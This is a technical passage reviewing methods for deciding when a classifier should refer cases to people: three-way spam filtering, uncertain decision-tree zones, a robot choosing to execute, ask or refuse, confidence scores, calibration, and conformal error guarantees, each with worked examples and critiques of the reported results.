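### A third folder for email

Spam filtering was an early application of these ideas. Most people mind losing a genuine message more than seeing an advertisement, and the recipient can settle doubtful cases. Zhou and colleagues set their thresholds on the odds that a message is spam. This differs from using probabilities only in scale, since a probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and 0.05 to odds of 1 to 19.

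The filter in Zhou, Yao and Luo's *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering* (2014) puts doubtful messages in a "suspected" folder for users to examine. It calculates its thresholds from a table of losses, whereas earlier three-category filters relied on intuition about tolerable errors. In the paper's experiments, it put fewer legitimate emails in the spam folder and performed better when the losses from errors were taken into account.

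The lower error rate is weak evidence that the thresholds work well. Any filter that moves messages from the spam folder to a third folder will tend to leave fewer legitimate ones in the spam folder, even if it picks them at random. The benefit to users depends on how many messages land in the third folder and whether users check it, because a legitimate email left unread there is about as lost as one in the spam folder.

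### Uncertain zones in decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of comparisons, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140. It gives the same answer to every case that reaches the same end point, or leaf, so the cases in a leaf are indiscernible to the tree. A patient at 141 and a patient at 190 may well reach the same leaf, although slightly different training data could have moved the threshold to 143 and separated them.

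Smits (2026), in *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones*, adds a zone on either side of each threshold. If the zone extends 5 units each way, a patient at 142 follows both branches, and the tree combines the two answers, weighting the lower branch 30% and the upper 70%. The tree flags the case as uncertain but still predicts a class. An operator who wants people to decide such cases has to add that step.

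Smits derives the ideal width of a zone from costs. The tree should flag a case if its chance of error exceeds λ, the cost of a flag divided by the cost of an error, which is Chow's rule applied to a single comparison. Because the chance of error near a threshold is unknown, Smits estimates the width in five indirect ways. The "margin" method uses the distance from the threshold to the nearest training case on the wrong side of it. "Node-bootstrap" draws new samples from the training cases, finds the best threshold in each, and uses the spread of those thresholds. None of the five formulas contains λ, so a hospital's zones would stay the same even if it decided that missed tumours were ten times worse than it had assumed.

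Smits tested the methods on 71 public datasets. An ordinary tree had an average accuracy of 72.2%. The margin method flagged 16.7% of cases and was right on 74.0% of the others. All five methods were significantly more accurate on the cases they left unflagged than the ordinary tree was on all cases, so the flagged cases tended to be harder than average. But Smits compared the methods only with a tree that decided every case. An ordinary tree can also abstain, by referring cases that fall in the leaves with the most mixed training cases, and Smits did not test whether the zones do better than this.

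The averages also hide some failures, including two in which the methods flagged the easier cases and kept the harder ones. On a dataset of German loan applicants, the margin method flagged 48% of cases and was 68.1% accurate on the rest, compared with 71.3% for the ordinary tree. On a collection of clothing photographs, another method flagged 70% and was right on only 41% of the rest, compared with 65% for the ordinary tree on the whole collection.

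Smits proves that the margin zone shrinks towards nothing as training data accumulate, and regards this as an advantage because the tree then behaves like an ordinary one. For referral it is a serious drawback, because more data will locate a threshold precisely but won't make the cases beside it easier to classify if the classes overlap there. In one simulated dataset, the best possible classifier would be wrong 14% of the time and the ordinary tree was wrong 26.5% of the time, but the margin method flagged just over 1% of cases.

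Smits presents a result on 11,183 mammography cases, 2.3% of them positive, as the strongest in practice. Node-bootstrap flagged 10.8% of the cases, and accuracy rose from 98.44% on all cases to 99.15% on the rest. The gain is only 0.71 percentage points because there were few errors to remove. The reported rates imply about 170 errors in total, about half of them among the roughly 1,200 flagged cases, so a radiologist reviewing the flagged cases would find an error in about one in fourteen.

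Accuracy is a poor guide when positive cases are so rare, since a system that declared every patient healthy would be right 97.7% of the time. Smits also reports F1 averaged over the two classes, which gives both classes equal weight. This was 0.764 on the unflagged cases, slightly below the ordinary tree's 0.775 on all cases. The gain in accuracy therefore does not show that the tree became better at finding tumours among the patients it classified itself. A different method, which flagged 5.5% of cases, raised accuracy less but increased F1 to 0.789.

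### A robot that can execute, ask or refuse

Derner applied three-way decisions to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask the person a question or refuse. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the robot has three types of bolt. The table of losses has twelve entries, one for each combination of the four conditions and three actions.

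| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Comparing execution with asking, and then asking with refusal, gives two conditions:

execute if p(clear) > 5 · p(ambiguous) + 2 · p(infeasible) + 18 · p(unsafe)

refuse if 4 · p(infeasible) + 5 · p(unsafe) > 3

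The robot asks in all other cases. If an instruction has a 94% chance of being clear and a 6% chance of being ambiguous, the robot executes it, because 0.94 is greater than 0.30. If the instruction instead has a 94% chance of being clear and a 6% chance of being unsafe, the robot asks, because 0.94 is less than 1.08. Chow's rule treats these two instructions alike, because it depends only on the largest probability.

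To get the probabilities, Derner first had a language model classify each instruction ten times and counted the votes. Depending on the model and its settings, the votes were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the instructions used for fitting. Ten identical votes should not imply complete certainty, so the method adds a small number ν to the count for each condition. After ten votes for "clear", the probability of "clear" is (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν), and the probability of each of the other three conditions is ν/(10 + 4ν). The robot then executes the instruction only if 10 + ν > 25ν, so ν must be below 5/12, or about 0.417.

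Derner fitted ν on household instructions for three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. In two of these six configurations, ν was 0.447 and 0.562, so the robot asked about every instruction that received all ten votes for "clear". Neither configuration executed any clear instructions in any test. One of them correctly gave 42 instructions all ten votes for "clear" in robot settings that were new to it, but still asked an unnecessary question about each.

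The same thing can happen to the platform with 80 posts. Its 50 posts without violent phrases all have a share of 0.04, so lowering β from 0.05 to 0.03 sends all of them to reviewers. When a confidence score takes only a few values, a small change in a threshold or an estimate can greatly change how many cases go to reviewers.

To solve this, Derner also had the model rate each instruction for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression, fitted on 432 labelled household instructions, combines these ratings with the votes. The complete system, CATWAY, needs eleven answers from the model for each decision. The tests used other household instructions, instructions from two new settings (a factory cell and a delivery robot), and TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation instructions by other researchers. The table gives the average loss per instruction over the six configurations.

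| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Single threshold on the top probability, as in Chow's rule | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Conformal rule, which acts on a set of plausible conditions | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Asking the model for an action and stating the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Asking the model for an action | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

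CATWAY was clearly better than asking the model what to do. Its advantage over the other fitted rules was limited to household instructions, where it differed significantly from the single threshold and the conformal rule in only two of the six configurations. Outside the household setting, it did not differ significantly from either rule. A robot builder could therefore have used a single threshold in the new settings without a demonstrable loss.

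The results do not show that CATWAY is safer either. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration, but neither did the conformal rule, and asking the model directly for an action led to only one unsafe execution. The robots also executed fewer clear household instructions with CATWAY, 72% compared with 92% when Derner asked the model directly.

Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using only the household data reserved for fitting, but drew up the list of variants after seeing test results. One variant accounted for the expected loss after the person's reply, as sequential theory recommends. When Derner counted the losses from both steps, this variant did slightly worse than CATWAY on household instructions (0.637 against 0.615) and about the same in the new settings (0.348 against 0.352). The replies were scripted and no robot moved. One question always made an ambiguous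 instruction clear, and a person who had given an unsafe instruction always confirmed it in the same words.

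## Measuring how doubtful a single case is

Cost thresholds and daily quotas need a confidence score for every case. Most classifiers already produce one, and researchers have proposed dozens of others. Some reflect how close the leading classes are, some how much models disagree, and some how unfamiliar the input is. The choice of score can therefore change which cases go to reviewers, even when every automatic label stays the same.

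### Scores from the class probabilities

A neural network computes one raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z1, …, zK into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z1) + … + exp(zK))

If the classes are numbered from most to least probable, four common scores are

top probability = p1

margin = p1 − p2

entropy = −(p1 ln p1 + … + pK ln pK)

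logit margin = z1 − z2 = ln(p1/p2)

A system refers cases with a low top probability, a low margin of either kind, or a high entropy. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the class probabilities of two images for which the choice among these measures matters.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 |
| Top probability | 0.60 | 0.55 |
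| Margin | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.87 |

If reviewers have time for only one image, they receive B when cases are ranked by top probability or entropy, and A when they are ranked by either margin. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, so both of B's less likely classes raise its score. The margins compare the top class only with the runner-up, which is much closer in A.

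With two classes, all four scores rank cases in the same order from most to least doubtful, because the margin equals 2p1 − 1, the logit margin rises with p1, and the entropy falls as p1 rises. A platform that only sorts posts into threats and permitted posts can therefore use any of them.

These scores mainly reflect ambiguity between known classes, and they can indicate high confidence on an input unlike anything in the training data. The last layer of a network multiplies a list of features by fixed weights to produce the logits, so an unusual input that doubles every feature roughly doubles the logits. Doubling logits of 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.88 to 0.98, although nothing in the training data supports the greater confidence.

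### Disagreement among several models

Developers can train several networks for the same task and check whether they agree. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes "deep ensembles", whose networks start from different random values, and a variant that takes less computation by combining versions of one network saved during training. Monte Carlo dropout also needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and in this method developers leave it on after training, so repeated passes over the same input give slightly different answers. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, used 50 passes per image, which multiplies the computation for each decision.

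The simplest score averages the members' probabilities and takes the largest. Another calculation splits the entropy of this average into two parts:

entropy of the average = average of the members' entropies + disagreement

The first part is called expected entropy and the second mutual information. Suppose four models give the following probabilities that a post is a threat.

| Post | Four models | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Disagreement |
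|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See you after school" | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Rare regional slang | 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |
| A threat in new coded language | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

The average probability is 0.50 for each of the first two posts, so a system that uses it refers both. The split attributes the doubt to overlapping classes in the first post and to a shortage of training examples in the second. None of the columns would lead a system to refer the coded threat, because the four models learned from the same posts and make the same mistake on it.

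### Distance from the training data

A system may detect such a post by comparing its features with those of the training examples. The features usually come from the layer just before the logits. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training example, with a sign change so that higher means more confident. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the closest class average and adjusts for how much the features normally vary:

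score = −(smallest value over classes of (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ))

Here φ is the list of features for the new input, μ is a class average, and Σ describes how the features vary and correlate within classes. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the class average is (0, 0). An input at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25. An input at (0, 1.5) is half as far away in a straight line, but its squared distance is 2.25/0.25 = 9, because the second feature rarely varies that much.

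Distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar a case is and can easily miss ambiguity. A post that resembles hundreds of training examples, half of them threats and half jokes, is very close to the training data but still hard to classify.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought wide attention to the gap between neural networks' confidence and their accuracy. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an older five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence substantially exceeded its accuracy.

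Guo and colleagues explain that once a network labels almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. This can even improve accuracy. In one network, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of its probabilities got worse. They also found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though they do not claim to have established the cause.

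They measure the gap with the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the test cases into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence with the accuracy in each bin, and weights the differences by the number of cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the earlier example, the platform's classifier was right on 7,700 of the 8,000 posts it kept and on 1,500 of the 2,000 it referred. If its average confidence was 0.99 in the larger group and 0.80 in the smaller, then with these groups as bins

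ECE = 0.8 × |0.9625 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0.75 − 0.80| = 0.032

Scores with an ECE of zero can still be useless for referral, like those of the classifier that gave every post a confidence of 0.92. Overconfidence on some cases in a bin can also cancel underconfidence on others.

Temperature scaling is a popular correction in which developers divide every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. This lowers the top probability if T is above 1 and raises it if T is below 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that developers can get the same result without the logits by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. Developers choose the T that gives the highest likelihood to the true labels of a separate set of cases. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes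 a similar method that chooses T so that the average confidence equals the accuracy.

A small set of labelled cases may be enough to fit T, because it is only one number. But the set has to contain at least one error. If the classifier gets every case right, the likelihood keeps rising as T approaches zero, and the correction makes the classifier completely certain of everything. Mattei and Loureiro mention the simple safeguard of forbidding values of T below 1.

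Dividing the logits by T never changes which one is largest, so the labels and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction to the logits that always has this property.

### When recalibration changes the cases referred

With two classes, temperature scaling does not change which cases a fixed quota selects. Let d be the logit for "threat" minus the logit for "permitted". The top probability after scaling is

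1 / (1 + exp(−|d|/T))

which rises with |d| for every positive T. The 2,000 posts with the lowest confidence are therefore always the 2,000 with the smallest |d|. The same holds for any strictly increasing function that a developer applies to the confidence score, because such a function cannot reverse the order of two cases.

Some methods preserve the order of the threat probabilities but change the order in which posts are referred. Platt scaling, an older method that Guo and colleagues describe, replaces d with a·d + b, and the constant b moves the point of greatest doubt. Suppose a = 1 and b = −1. Before scaling, a post with d = −0.5 was permitted with a confidence of 0.62, and a post with d = 1 was classified as a threat with a confidence of 0.73. After scaling, the first post's confidence is 0.82 and the second's is 0.50, so the platform would now refer the second post before the first.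 Isotonic regression, which replaces the probabilities with a rising series of steps, can create ties that the platform then has to break.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the ranking of cases by confidence, although *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) claims that it preserves the ranking and therefore has no effect on selective prediction. Suppose the probabilities for images A and B above came from scaling with T = 2. The network's original outputs were then about (0.703, 0.297, 0.000) for A and (0.749, 0.131, 0.120) for B. B had the higher top probability before scaling, but A has it afterwards. The logit margin avoids this problem because dividing the logits by T shrinks every margin in the same proportion.

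Calibration matters much more when the thresholds come from costs. In the worked example with perfect reviewers, the platform clears posts at or below 0.05 and removes those at or above 0.90. If its classifier is overconfident and needs T = 2, a post with a stated threat probability of 0.04 should be at 0.17, and one at 0.95 should be at 0.81. Both should go to a reviewer, at a cost of 1 each. With the uncorrected scores, the platform instead clears the first, for an expected loss of 3.4, and removes the second, for an expected loss of 1.9.

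### The best possible score

Even a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on average may not rank cases in the best order. Suppose it gives its label a probability of 0.8 on each of 1,000 posts and is right on 800 of them. It is always right on the half written in ordinary English and right 60% of the time on the half written in slang. The stated probability is correct on average, but a system that could tell the two halves apart would refer the slang posts. *Knowing When to Answer* calls this average property weak calibration. The top probability is the ideal score only under strong calibration, in which the confidence matches the chance of being right on each individual input.

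Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, describe the ideal score with a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They treat each referral decision as a test between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. The best score is the ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c(x) is the density of input x among the cases the classifier gets right and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. Of all rules that refer the same share of correct decisions, a threshold on this ratio lets the fewest errors through. By Bayes' theorem,

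p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [P(right | x) / P(wrong | x)] × [P(wrong) / P(right)]

and the second factor is the same for every input. Ranking by the ratio is thus the same as ranking by the chance of error, which Franc and colleagues had already shown to be optimal. Heng and Soh's earlier version stated that calibration on average was enough to make the top probability optimal; the current version requires it at every input. The logit margin is also optimal if, in addition, nearly all the probability is on the top two classes.

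The value of the ratio is that it suggests other ways to estimate the chance of error. Heng and Soh divide the training examples into those the classifier labels correctly and those it labels incorrectly, then measure the distance from a new input to each group. Their nearest-neighbour version is

score = ln(distance to misclassified examples) − ln(distance to correctly classified examples)

If an input is 4 units from the misclassified examples and 2 from the correctly classified ones, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it is equally far from both, the score is 0. A second version uses Mahalanobis distances. Both versions need enough misclassified training examples, which may be a problem for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

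Heng and Soh also add a multiple of the logit margin to these scores. They prove that, under a further assumption about the densities, the sum is optimal if both parts are. Adding to an already optimal score would not improve it, so the proof does not explain why the combination helps. Any gain has to come from errors that only one of the parts detects.

### Classifiers trained to abstain

All these scores work with an existing classifier. Developers can instead train a network to decide when to abstain. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, has an extra output that accepts or rejects each case. The network learns to classify and to reject cases together, for a chosen coverage (the share of cases it accepts). Deep Gamblers adds "abstain" to the list of classes.

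*AbstainGNN* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies such training to classifying graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The aim is to minimize selective risk at a required coverage. The method turns the coverage requirement into a fixed penalty λ for each referred case, which plays the same role as the review cost in Chow's rule. But the switch between accepting and referring is abrupt, so standard training methods, which rely on small gradual improvements, cannot adjust it directly.

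Lin and colleagues therefore analyse a smoother loss. They prove an upper limit on the expected loss for new cases. This limit rises when examples of the same class are widely scattered in the network's internal representation, and their training objective adds a penalty for such scatter to the ordinary classification loss. They train the classifier first and then fit the abstention function to its predictions. In their most notable result, on a collection of molecules called MUTAG, the method reduced risk by an average of 16.8% in relative terms. A reduction of this size would lower a selective risk of 10% to about 8.3%.

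Abstention can also make the remaining probabilities more trustworthy. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay proposed this aim in *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) and called it selective calibration. Their system rejects cases whose probabilities are likely to be wrong, even if those probabilities are high, and may keep a case at 0.5 if 0.5 is accurate. In the example of the 1,000 posts at 0.8, the probabilities are already calibrated on average. Rejecting the slang posts would remove every error but upset the calibration, because the remaining posts would all be classified correctly while their stated confidence stayed at 0.8. Accurate probabilities are useful to someone who will act on them, but a platform that wants to reduce its errors should not keep a post at 0.5 just because that probability is accurate.

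### Do elaborate scores beat the top probability?

Researchers often compare scores by average selective risk, formally the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). They rank the test cases by score, calculate the error rate among the cases kept at each level of coverage, and average these rates. A lower AURC is better, and both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking reduce it.

Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision ranks above a randomly chosen error in confidence. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a better AUROC does not always mean better selective accuracy. Suppose a classifier makes two errors in ten cases. One confidence score ranks the errors first and last, and another ranks them fifth and sixth. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.5. At 40% coverage, the system keeps the four most confident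 cases, which include one error under the first score and none under the second.

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other. They used six image collections, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a newer design), and averaged most results over five training runs. The table shows the convolutional network's average selective risk, in per cent, on ordinary test images from four of the collections.

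| Score | Wildlife cameras | Tissue slides | Photographs, 100 classes | Photographs, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 6.23 | 1.01 | 7.02 | 0.56 |
| Top probability, averaged over dropout passes | 5.26 | 0.69 | 6.70 | 0.52 |
| Entropy | 6.27 | 1.01 | 7.70 | 0.56 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 0.50 | 7.27 | 0.53 |
| Abstention score of Deep Gamblers | 10.1 | 0.41 | 8.98 | 0.54 |

ConfidNet is an additional network trained to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Their baselines include the average over dropout passes, which requires 50 passes instead of one. This average improved on the single-pass score on all six datasets with the convolutional network and on five of six with the transformer.

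The tissue slides are an exception to the general conclusion. ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers cut the average risk there by half or more, though results varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs. An operator with unusual data should therefore test several scores. Deep Gamblers training improved the classifier's predictions more than its abstention score. That score did worse than the ordinary top probability on four of the six collections, but the top probability of the network trained this way, averaged over dropout passes, had the lowest risk of all on three collections.

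They also found a technical fault that makes the top probability look worse than it is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so very high probabilities round to exactly 1, and logit differences of 20 and 30 give tied scores. For the transformer on photographs in ten classes, calculating with 32 bits rather than 64 raised the average selective risk from 0.095% to 0.348%. Greater precision removes nearly all of this loss without any new method.

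Heng and Soh's comparison is more favourable to alternatives. They tested CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, and EVA, a conventional image classifier, on photographs in 1,000 classes, and DistilBERT, a small language model, on product reviews. These are the average selective risks, in per cent, on ordinary test data.

| Score | Images, CLIP | Images, EVA | Reviews, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
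| Top probability | 9.08 | 3.32 | 12.2 |
| Logit margin | 4.83 | 2.33 | 12.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 10.5 | 4.00 | 19.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, right against wrong | 4.60 | 2.60 | 12.4 |
| The same plus logit margin | 3.98 | 2.31 | 12.0 |
| Mahalanobis, right against wrong, plus logit margin | 4.13 | 2.26 | 12.2 |

Most of the improvement on images came from the logit margin, which requires only one subtraction and no training data. For EVA, it lowered the risk by 0.99 percentage points, and the best combination lowered it by only another 0.07. Distance alone did worse than the top probability in all three tests. On reviews, the logit margin also did slightly worse than the top probability, and the best score, which combined Mahalanobis distances with the top probability, reduced the risk only from 12.2% to 11.9%. With CLIP, the nearest-neighbour combination needed little data to match the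 logit margin. Its risk was 4.81% with 0.1% of the labelled images, or about one per class, and 4.17% with 10% of them.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), a newer comparison, helps explain why distances add so little. It tested 19 existing scores on five image classifiers, using corrupted and unusual images. Shin and Kim argue that the top probability has a blind spot because, for small changes to an input, it responds to only one direction among the network's 768 features. This argument is weak by itself, since any single-number score has the same limitation. They accept that it shows only where extra information might lie.

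In their experiments, comparing an input only with training examples of its predicted class, instead of all training examples, raised the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 percentage points. The gain fell to about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with the top softmax probability, because the distance mostly measured how well the classes separate, which the softmax probabilities already reflect.

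Shin and Kim therefore remove the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, they measure the distance to the 100th nearest correctly classified example of the predicted class. They convert this distance and the top probability to percentiles and combine them into a score called CANARY. CANARY matched or improved on the top probability in 382 of 385 test conditions, but this is limited evidence because 375 of the conditions are the same five classifiers on 75 corrupted versions of one image collection. The gains are also small. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for the strongest of three classifiers they highlight and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest. Shin and Kim did not test the logit margin, the serious alternative that takes the least computation, so their results do not show whether CANARY would beat it.

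### Can doubt be split into noise and ignorance?

The ensemble calculation seems to distinguish doubt caused by the data from doubt caused by a lack of knowledge. Expected entropy should be high where the classes overlap, and disagreement should be high where training examples are scarce. If this worked, an operator could send cases with high expected entropy to someone with more context and collect training data for cases with high disagreement.

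Jaeger and colleagues tested this account's predictions that expected entropy finds more errors on ordinary test images and that disagreement is better at detecting classes absent from training. With the convolutional network, expected entropy had a lower average risk on five of the six ordinary test sets, but disagreement had no consistent advantage on new classes. For animals absent from the wildlife classifier's training data, the average risk was 21.8% with disagreement and 17.5% with expected entropy. They concluded that they could not distinguish the two types of uncertainty in their experiments.

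This is evidence against a method of measurement and does not refute the distinction itself. Jaeger and colleagues measured the disagreement between dropout passes through a single network, and independently trained networks might disagree more where data are scarce. A defender of the distinction can also point out that the remedies differ.

However, what counts as noise depends on what the system records. "See you after school" is irreducibly ambiguous to a classifier that reads only the post, but may be clear to one that also reads the conversation. Expected entropy is also an estimate from models that may be wrong. In the table of four models, it was low for the coded threat because all four had learned the same mistake. The two parts don't cover every reason for doubt, either. Ruggieri and Pugnana treat a poor choice of model as a separate problem and suggest switching to another model.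 The calculation can also count a gap in the written rule as noise in the data, although the platform could remove that doubt by rewriting the rule.

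## Conformal prediction and other error guarantees

Conformal prediction compares each new case with a held-out sample of labelled cases and outputs a set of labels guaranteed to contain the true one at a chosen rate, however inaccurate the classifier's probabilities are. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. A platform can use the sets to choose which posts to refer, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the automatic decisions, which can have a considerably higher error rate.

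### Split conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version of conformal prediction. The operator chooses ε, the share of prediction sets that may miss the true label, and then follows four steps.

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.
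2. Score each one by how badly the classifier did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For a new case, compute the same score for every possible label, and output each label that scores q or less.

With 99 held-out cases and ε = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.62, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.38. A post with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07 gets one label, and a post with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both.

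The method assumes that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score for its true label then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label. In general, if no scores are tied,

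1 − ε ≤ P(set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1)

Conformal researchers call this probability coverage, but "containment" avoids confusion with the share of cases that a system decides by itself.

The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the sets become larger and less useful. A very small held-out sample also makes the sets larger. With ε = 0.1 and fewer than nine held-out cases, k is greater than n, so the set must include every label to keep the guarantee.

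The simplest referral rule sends a case to a person unless its set contains exactly one label. With two classes and this score, the rule is a threshold on the top probability. If q is 0.62, posts with a top probability of 0.62 or less get both labels, so the platform refers them. If q is 0.30, a label needs a probability of at least 0.70, so posts with a top probability below 0.70 get an empty set and are also referred. Conformal prediction therefore ranks posts the same way as Chow's rule and differs only in how it sets the threshold.

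Referrals can increase when ε is raised as well as when it is lowered. The platform's classifier is right on 92% of posts, so at ε = 0.08, q is about 0.5 and almost every set contains one label. At ε = 0.03, many sets contain both labels, which sends more posts to reviewers. Raising ε to 0.10 also gives reviewers more work. The share of sets that contain the correct label has to fall to about 90%, so about 200 of every 10,000 posts get an empty set even though the classifier would have labelled them correctly.

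### What 90% containment leaves open

Take 1,000 cases with two classes, and suppose that 90% of the sets contain the true label. If 300 sets contain both labels, those 300 are bound to include the true one. The other 700 sets contain one label each, and only 600 of them can be right, since 900 sets in total contain the truth. The system's automatic decisions are therefore about 86% accurate, and reviewers see none of the 100 misses. When no set is empty,

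selective risk = share of sets that miss / coverage

which is 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%, in this example. For the platform with a selective risk of 3.75% at 80% coverage, containment is 97%.

The misses may also be concentrated in one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that always contain the correct label for group A and never for group B have 90% containment overall. No method can guarantee 90% for every input without further assumptions, but an operator can measure containment separately for known groups and for sets of each size. Containment among one-label sets is the accuracy of the automatic decisions.

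Finally, the 90% is an average over all the held-out samples the operator might have drawn. With 99 held-out cases, the long-run share of prediction sets that contain the correct label varies from sample to sample around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the share is typically between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

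### Bounding the errors among accepted cases

An operator could keep lowering ε until the measured selective risk looked acceptable, but repeated attempts on the same sample make a lucky result more likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow for this. The operator chooses a target for selective risk and a small probability of failure δ. Their procedure sorts m held-out cases by confidence and tries about log₂ m thresholds, halving the search range each time. At each threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted held-out cases and solves for b in

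P(this many errors or fewer, if the true error rate is b) = δ / (number of thresholds tried)

The procedure accepts more cases if b is below the target and fewer otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out sample, the true error rate among accepted cases is at most the final b. The operator has to check the final b, because it can be well above the target if the confidence score ranks cases badly.

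Such certainty requires a lot of data. Suppose m is 1,000 and δ is 0.001, and the classifier makes no errors on the 500 cases it accepts. The equation becomes (1 − b)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0001, which gives a b of 1.8%, so even 500 correct decisions with no errors are not enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on photographs with δ = 0.001, using about 5,000 held-out images for the two smaller collections and 25,000 for the largest. The table gives the share of test images that the classifier could decide by itself.

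| Photographs | Target of 2% errors | Target of 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| 100 classes | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| 1,000 classes | 25.9% | 48.8% |

The error rate on test images stayed below the computed bound in all 38 reported combinations of classifier, task and target. But on the harder collections, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% meant referring more than half of the images to people. The networks date from about 2015, and a more accurate classifier could refer fewer images.

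*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests each candidate threshold by trying to reject the hypothesis that its selective risk exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 5%, δ is 0.1, and the classifier makes 25 errors on 700 accepted cases. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of 25 or fewer errors would be about 0.05. This is below δ, so the threshold passes. With 30 errors it would fail, even though the observed error rate of 4.3% is below the target.

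Testing more thresholds increases the chance of a false pass. One correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. Another tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure, so every test can use the full δ. The operator must choose this order before seeing the data. The strictest thresholds accept few cases, but with a target of 5% the first test needs at least 45 accepted cases to pass, even if none is an error. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the thresholds that pass meet the target, so the operator can choose the one that refers the fewest cases.

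The same tests can control several risks at once. In one experiment with photographs in ten classes, Angelopoulos and colleagues used one threshold for flagging unfamiliar images and another for building label sets. They required the system to flag at most 5% of ordinary images and to leave the true label out of at most 1% of the label sets for the ordinary images it did not flag. The chosen thresholds also flagged more than 99% of 10,000 images from a different collection. The guarantee does not cover this last result, because it applies only to images like those in the held-out sample.

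### Bounding the average loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For referral, the loss could be 1 when the system decides a case by itself and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising the minimum confidence can only remove such errors. The method then uses the lowest minimum for which

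(automatic errors among the n held-out cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

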